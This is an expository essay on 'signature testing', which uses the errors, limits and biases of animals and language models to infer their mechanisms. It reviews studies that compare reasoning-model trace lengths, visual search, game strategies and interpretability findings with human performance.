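In 2022 Alex Taylor and colleagues argued that comparative psychologists focus too much on whether animals pass a test, because too many mechanisms could explain a pass. They recommended "signature testing", which looks at the full range of an animal's errors, limits and biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a signature is more diagnostic the more hypotheses it eliminates.

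The task with items A to E shows how a few tests can narrow the possibilities.

| Test | Separate reward tallies | Ordered positions | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against D | Chooses B | Chooses B | Chooses B |
| Items further apart | Usually easier | Easier | Harder |
| B against D after much extra practice with D and E | Chooses D | Chooses B | Chooses B |

An animal can pass the usual test using any of the three methods, so passing does not show which one it used. The effect of distance distinguishes step-by-step reasoning from the other two, and the effect of extra practice distinguishes reward tallies from ordered positions.

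As the example of systems A and B showed, a signature is strong evidence only if plausible rival explanations make it unlikely. Mistakes are often useful because many methods lead to the right answer, but few lead to the same unusual wrong one. It also helps if researchers use a theory to predict the mistake before they look for it.

Cheng and Lippl added an exception to an ordered series. For example, C beats D and D beats E, but E beats C. A learner that only assigns ranks must get part of this loop wrong. One that only memorises pairs can learn the loop but cannot work out that B, which comes before the loop in the series, should beat F, which comes after it. A learner that combines ranks with memory can learn the loop and also work out that B beats F, but their theory predicts that the exception will distort its ranks and cause particular mistakes on new pairs. The language models they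 trained on such series generalised successfully but also made the predicted kinds of mistakes.

The main objection to signature testing is that different mechanisms can produce the same signature, just as they can produce the same correct answers. Reward tallies and ordered positions both produce the usual distance effect. The reversed effect doesn't identify a single mechanism either, since almost any process that works through the premises in sequence and sometimes makes mistakes will do worse when there are more steps. A signature therefore usually indicates a family of mechanisms. Two systems in the same family may still differ in how they store the premises, what they do after a mistake and how they would handle a contradiction.

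Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting several signatures, but only if each adds new information. If two signatures are independent and each is four times as likely under one mechanism as under its rival, together they multiply the odds by 16. If the second follows from the first, the odds rise only fourfold. For instance, longer response times and more errors on distant pairs may both result from the same extra steps, so they should not count as independent evidence.

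The absence of a signature can also mislead, because an animal that answers every question correctly has no errors to compare, and one that fails every question may not have understood the task. The test has to be hard enough to produce mistakes but easy enough that the animal still uses the method under investigation. Response times can help when accuracy is too high to vary. When two mechanisms produce the same behaviour, disrupting one suspected mechanism can help show which one the animal is using.

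## Tests that compare language-model reasoning with human reasoning

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. We no longer need tests to show that language models can solve problems that demand reasoning. It is much less clear how they solve them and whether people reach their answers in a similar way.

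Language models provide two kinds of evidence that a chimpanzee cannot, though both are easy to over-interpret. Many models write out steps before they answer, and researchers can record and change a model's internal activity.

### Response times and written reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with rewards for correct answers, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The written steps are called its reasoning trace. In a November 2025 PNAS paper, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared the length of these traces with the time people took on the same problems. They measured the traces in tokens rather than seconds because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

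The final version covered seven kinds of problem, including sums, syllogisms, judgements about causes, and puzzles about how one coloured grid turns into another. The reasoning traces came from DeepSeek-R1. Their length correlated with people's response times at 0.57 on average within a task and at 0.97 across tasks, according to Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026). Sums took both people and models the least effort and the grid puzzles took the most, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

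The higher figure is less informative because it is based on seven averages, and the tasks differ so much that many crude measures of difficulty would probably rank them similarly. The correlation of 0.57 is for problems of the same kind, and it means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people took.

Three critical letters followed in the same journal. Vankov and colleagues suspected that the traces reflected learned wordiness. They changed a setting that is supposed to control how much effort the model GPT-OSS-120B puts into reasoning, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about problems as trivial as 2 + 2. Another critic suggested that a trace may help a model reach an answer without describing how the model reaches it. Dujmović objected to the inference itself, using an analogy with a bird and a car.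 (Both take longer over longer journeys, for example, but they don't move by the same mechanism.)

De Varda and colleagues replied that they had not claimed that people and models share an algorithm, only that both spend more effort on more demanding problems. Two very different algorithms could do that.

In May 2026, Hu and Wang published a test of whether the effort setting affects how closely the length of a model's reasoning traces matches human response times. They ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting. But the setting barely changed the length of the traces, and did not change it at all on arithmetic. By Hu and Wang's own criterion, an unchanged match is uninformative if the setting fails to change the traces. They suggest that the setting only limits how much a model can write, while training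 has already fixed how much it writes about each problem. That may be right, but their statistical evidence is weak. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort makes no difference to the match as if it makes one, and researchers usually want a ratio of at least 3 before they call such evidence even moderate.

Their arithmetic results are stronger evidence against the wordiness objection. People took reliably longer on sums that required carrying when the numbers were written as digits, but not when they were written as words. The larger model's traces showed the same difference. A habit of writing a fixed amount about every sum would not produce this pattern, but copying might, because written solutions to sums with carrying contain more steps.

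Hu and Wang also cite an experiment on reasoning distillation, in which engineers train a student model to imitate the traces of a teacher that learned from reward. The students' reasoning looked like the teachers', but its average correlation with human effort was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the teachers. So imitating long traces is not enough to reproduce the teachers' correlation with human effort, and learning from reward may contribute to it. But engineers often use distillation to make smaller models, so the students and teachers may also have differed in size.

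The match also extends to judgements that have no standard written method. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a content policy. Three reasoning models judged the same pairs. When the two posts were equally offensive, because they used the same slur or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer and all three models wrote considerably longer reasoning traces. The overall relation was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in a model's trace length went with just over one extra second of human time, compared with a median decision time of 11 seconds.

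People and models can respond differently to difficulty even when the effort they spend is strongly correlated across problems. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, argues that both register which problems are hard but follow opposite policies about when to stop. This difference appears only when the analysis compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose people and models both spend longer on puzzle 12 than on puzzle 3, and their average effort on each puzzle matches well. The people who fail puzzle 12 might still give up sooner than those who solve it, while a model's failed attempts run longer than its successful ones.

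The match is weaker for some other tasks. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of how likely a conclusion was. For most models, trace length was more closely related to how much people disagreed with each other than to how long people took to answer. People also gave many ratings near the middle of the scale, which models rarely did.

### Finding a letter in a crowd

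Visual search provides a more precise prediction to test than "harder problems take longer". Suppose a person has to say whether a display contains a red T. If all the other letters are black Ts, the red one stands out immediately, however many there are. If the others are red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, and each extra letter lengthens the search. Psychologists interpret the constant search times in the first case as a sign that people process the whole display at once, and the rising times in the second as a sign that their attention moves through it bit by bit.

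Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, had models that handle both images and text search for a target in displays of 4 to 32 letters, and measured reasoning tokens instead of response time. On the easy displays, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used about the same number of tokens regardless of how many letters there were. On the harder ones, when the target was present, it used about five more tokens for each additional letter. Across 16 conditions, its average token count correlated at 0.73 with people's response times from an earlier experiment.

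GPT-5.5 may have written more only because it had more small shapes to make out. Wick tested this by blurring the images. The model put at least as much effort into sharp images as into mildly blurred ones, so most of its effort did not go into recognising letters.

The models departed from the human pattern when the target was missing. Someone who checks n letters one at a time finds a target after (n + 1)/2 letters on average, but has to check all n to be sure it is absent. Each additional letter should therefore add about twice as much time when the target is absent. In the human data, each additional letter added 25.7 milliseconds when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present. For GPT-5.5, each additional letter added fewer tokens when the target was absent (2.9) than when it was present (5.0).

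Wick suggests that the reversal may occur because the models do not check the letters one after another, or because they write extra text to confirm a target they have found and stop early when they find none. But the reversal did not occur in every task. When all the letters were black and the model had to find a T among Ls, GPT-5.5 spent 12.5 tokens per additional letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, the same order as in humans. The cause of the reversal is therefore not a general feature of how GPT-5.5 searches.

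Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which decides for itself how much to write, wrote three or four tokens for each of these all-black displays and answered correctly every time. We can't tell from its token count how it searched, but its errors in another task are informative. People quickly notice a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they should also find it easy to confirm that no bar is tilted. Claude was right in only 51 of 100 trials with no tilted bar, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 answered all of them correctly but wrote a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when confirming that no bar among tilted ones was vertical.

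The two models thus had trouble in the same place, but people have trouble elsewhere. The difficulty showed in Claude's accuracy and in GPT-5.5's effort, so either measure alone would have missed it in one of the models. Wick notes that the wording may be a confound, because the question contained the word "tilted" in one version of the task and "vertical" in the other.

### Outguessing an opponent

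Mentalization means using a theory of mind, the ability researchers looked for in chimpanzees, to guide one's own choices. Researchers often test models for it with short stories about characters who hold false beliefs, but the models' training data may include many similar stories. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) instead used repeated games, in which each choice depends on how that opponent has been playing. The study compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from four families.

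In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participant played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to the participant's choices. Sohail and colleagues compared three ways in which a player might learn:

| Strategy | What the player keeps track of |
|---|---|
| Reward learning | How well working and shirking have paid |
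| First-order beliefs | How often the employer inspects |
| Second-order beliefs | How often the employer inspects, and how the player's own choices change what the employer will do |

The researchers wrote each strategy as a set of equations and fitted the equations to each group's choices. The equations for second-order beliefs best predicted the choices of both people and GPT-5. The payoffs of people and GPT-5 did not differ significantly.

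The equation that best fits a player's choices can still describe them poorly, so Sohail and colleagues used the fitted equations to simulate the game and compared the results with the real choices. The simulated people switched between working and shirking in 48 per cent of rounds, close to the true 46 per cent. The simulated GPT-5 switched in 43 per cent and the real one in 53 per cent, so the equations missed something about how GPT-5 played. The mismatch was worst for a DeepSeek model. Reward learning fitted its choices best, but the simulation chose to work in 66 per cent of rounds and the model itself in 1.4 per cent. The model had hardly learned anything, which a table of best-fitting strategies would not have shown.

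Some models earned more when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash improved a great deal under this prompt even though its predictions were worse than chance, so accurate prediction probably doesn't explain all of the gains. Groups that switched more often also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models repeat the same choice less often.

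The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, and GPT-5 did better. It also identified the opponent's level more accurately than people did. But the test conditions differed. Every prompt to the models included the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and had three seconds to choose. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would be stronger if people had seen the same history. Without that test, GPT-5's advantage could come from its record of past rounds as much as from any skill at inferring opponents' strategies.

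### Errors that follow from predicting text

Researchers can predict a model's errors from its training instead of looking for signatures of human reasoning. Thomas McCoy and colleagues did this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression here means producing text one token at a time, with each token predicted from the ones before. They compared models with people, whose back pain and love of fatty foods come from a mismatch between how they evolved and how they live. Likewise, language models adapted to predicting internet text, so they should remain sensitive to how probable text is, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

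Reversing a list of words is such a task. An ordinary computer program reverses any list equally well. A system that learned to predict text may in effect combine two considerations:

P(answer given question) ∝ P(answer) × P(question given answer)

The first term on the right is how common the answer is as a piece of text, and the second is how well it fits the question. Suppose the correct answer fits the question 20 times better than a near miss, but the near miss is 50 times as common. The model then gives the near miss 2.5 times the probability of the correct answer. If the two were equally common, the correct answer would be 20 times as probable as the near miss. Models did reverse lists better when the result was a probable sequence of words.

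In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, but like them it was more accurate when the examples and tasks were probable. It also needed fewer tokens to reach an answer in those cases. Trace length therefore depends partly on how familiar the text is, so in the studies of response times it may match human effort partly because people also find familiar things easier. Since o1 dates from 2024, these results do not show how strong the effect is in current models.

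Ciphers offer another way to test models on unfamiliar text. In a Caesar cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used nonsense words, which a model is unlikely to have seen. DeepSeek-R1 could decode such a text. But when the correct encoding was "udnler coptzh", all five of its attempts were wrong, although its reasoning contained correct intermediate steps. In two attempts it ended the second word with "thz" instead of "tzh", putting the very common pair "th" in place of the rare "tz". McCoy and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of slip, but five attempts are far too few to confirm it. A tired person might also swap two letters, so the swap alone would not identify the mechanism.

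The theory's advantage is that it predicts where language models will make errors. To show that these errors differ from human ones, researchers would still have to give people the same lists and ciphers, because people are also influenced by what they expect to read.

However, exposure to human judgements evidently does not guarantee that a language model will pick up the habits behind them. Suppose a car won't start, and either an empty tank or a flat battery could be the reason. Finding the tank empty should make a flat battery seem less likely, but people tend to revise their estimate too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* reports that most of the language models it tested do not show this bias and follow rules more strictly than people, who seem to allow for unmentioned causes.

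### How test conditions change the result

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. The higher score is closer to a measure of competence because it shows what the model can do under conditions that suit it. The standard score is better for comparing the model with others that have taken the test in the same way.

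A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model fails a test because it lacks an ability or because the set-up hides it. In the simplest problems, the solver sees ABC become ABE and must work out that MNO becomes MNQ. Millière and Rathkopf describe how Webb and colleagues found that models match or beat the average person on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, and that models count unreliably without a tool for it. A person can look back at the new alphabet and count along it with a finger.

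If Webb and colleagues are right, a model that can use a program to count should solve the shuffled version. If it still fails, it more likely lacks the ability to reason by analogy, because the program does the counting but the model must still find the analogy.

Limits on computation, like an awkward task, can hide an ability. One experimental model repeats its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. In one example, someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to complete the sentence by naming what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A test that allowed only a few repetitions could therefore miss the model's ability to answer correctly.

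There is no obvious way to decide how many repetitions or tokens equal a minute of human thought. Researchers can avoid having to choose by testing people and models under several limits. For example, they can plot a person's accuracy after five seconds and after a minute, and a model's accuracy after 100 tokens and after 1,000. They can then compare the shapes of the two curves, and which kinds of error disappear first, without converting tokens into seconds.

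### Looking inside the model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One part of its internal activity estimated the sum, another determined that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model produced a description of the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 is carried. This description reflected how people write about addition but poorly described the model's own processing.

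This is much stronger evidence about the method than a correct answer or a reasoning trace, but it does not rule out that people use a similar method. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head may also estimate the size of the sum and work out the last digit, and people's reports of how they think can be wrong too. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model with people doing mental arithmetic rather than with schoolbook instructions.

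Nobody can yet explain a whole model in this way. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team was shifting to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Evidence about models' internal mechanisms therefore usually concerns one kind of behaviour in one model.

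Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories about everyday events. In one, coffee is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79 per cent of people answered "colder". When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 per cent did, although the stew was also on the table. Changing such details affected the models similarly. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the scores of one of Google's Gemma models had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy.

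Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause of this similarity in the model's attention heads. They took a story such as "The painting is north of Ali" and changed either the relation, to "south of", or the object, to "mountain". They copied the activity of one head at a time from the changed story into the original and measured the effect on the answer. They found that some heads responded mainly to relations and others mainly to objects. When they switched off the heads that responded to objects, the model's match with people fell sharply. Switching off the heads that responded to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random.

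They conclude that both people and language models solve such problems largely by pattern matching, in which the situation as a whole prompts a response, rather than by applying an abstract model of how the world works. The experiment supports this better for the model than for people. Switching off the heads that responded to objects also reduced the model's accuracy more than switching off other heads did, so part of the lost similarity to people may reflect general damage. The most accurate models also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent right, compared with 71 per cent for people and 61 per cent for the Gemma model.

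Some of the human "errors" may also be sensible readings. Someone who reads about stew and a stove may assume that the writer mentioned the stove because the stew is about to go on it. This reader is using the content of the story, as Studdiford and Lupyan argue, but may still be reasoning correctly about heat.

### What each kind of evidence supports

These studies support claims of different strength, even when they all report that models and people are "similar".

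| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The system can solve problems like these under these conditions | Almost everything about the method |
| Success with controls | The success does not depend on the cues or stored answers that the controls removed | Which of the remaining methods it uses |
| Matching signatures on material unlikely to be in the training data | The two systems probably use methods of the same general kind | Whether the individual steps and representations match |
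| Intervention on an identified mechanism | That mechanism contributes to the behaviour in this system | Whether the other system has a counterpart |

Solving an open problem in mathematics is extremely strong evidence of a model's ability. But a simple task, such as searching for a red T, can provide better evidence about whether the model's reasoning is similar to a human's, because psychologists know the pattern of human performance on the task and what usually produces it.

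A model may have copied a signature from its training text, so randomly generated displays, nonsense words, and games whose course depends on the players are safer tests than famous puzzles. The measurement should also be hard to imitate. Models can easily learn from text that people find large sums difficult, but they are much less likely to learn how many milliseconds each extra letter adds to a person's search time.

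Intervention comes last in the table because it tests causes, but it is not automatically stronger evidence of similarity than a signature. Researchers might know exactly how a model adds two numbers without knowing whether people do the same. The most convincing study would identify a mechanism in a model, use it to predict an error that nobody had reported in people, and then find that error in new volunteers. Studdiford and Lupyan did part of this by showing that the activity of the heads that responded to objects helped predict people's accuracy on stories not used in the fitting.

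### Holding people to the same standard

Human participants need the same checks as the models. A volunteer who solves a puzzle may have seen it before, so success alone is weak evidence of reasoning in people too. Online volunteers may also paste the questions into a chatbot, which would make them resemble the models because they had copied the answers. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for a separate group of participants who matched the models suspiciously well and found no sign of one.

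Researchers also need to know whether human errors are a stable pattern or just lapses of attention. When Studdiford and Lupyan gave 70 further volunteers some of the same questions twice, accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and people who had answered wrongly the first time were much more likely to do so again. Some defended their wrong answers. If being misled by a change from coffee to stew showed that a model cannot really reason, it would show the same about most of these volunteers. A critic could reasonably reply that people recognise such mistakes when they stop to think. Testing that would require another experiment, in which people and models both get a second chance and the same advice to check their answers.

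Researchers can't disable part of a person's brain as easily as they can disable an attention head in a model, but they can use milder interventions, such as limiting the time, adding a second task that occupies memory, or removing pencil and paper. Wick suggests showing people the search displays only briefly, to see whether they then perform more like the models.

In the inspection game, copies of the same model behaved almost identically, while human players varied widely, so an average "human strategy" may describe few actual people. A useful baseline is how well one person's answers predict another's. Without it, it would be hard to tell whether a moderate correlation between a model and a person reflects a difference between machines and people or only the ordinary difference between two people. In 15 of the 22 combinations of topic and format, the Gemma model's answers matched those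 of individual people about as well as people's answers matched one another.
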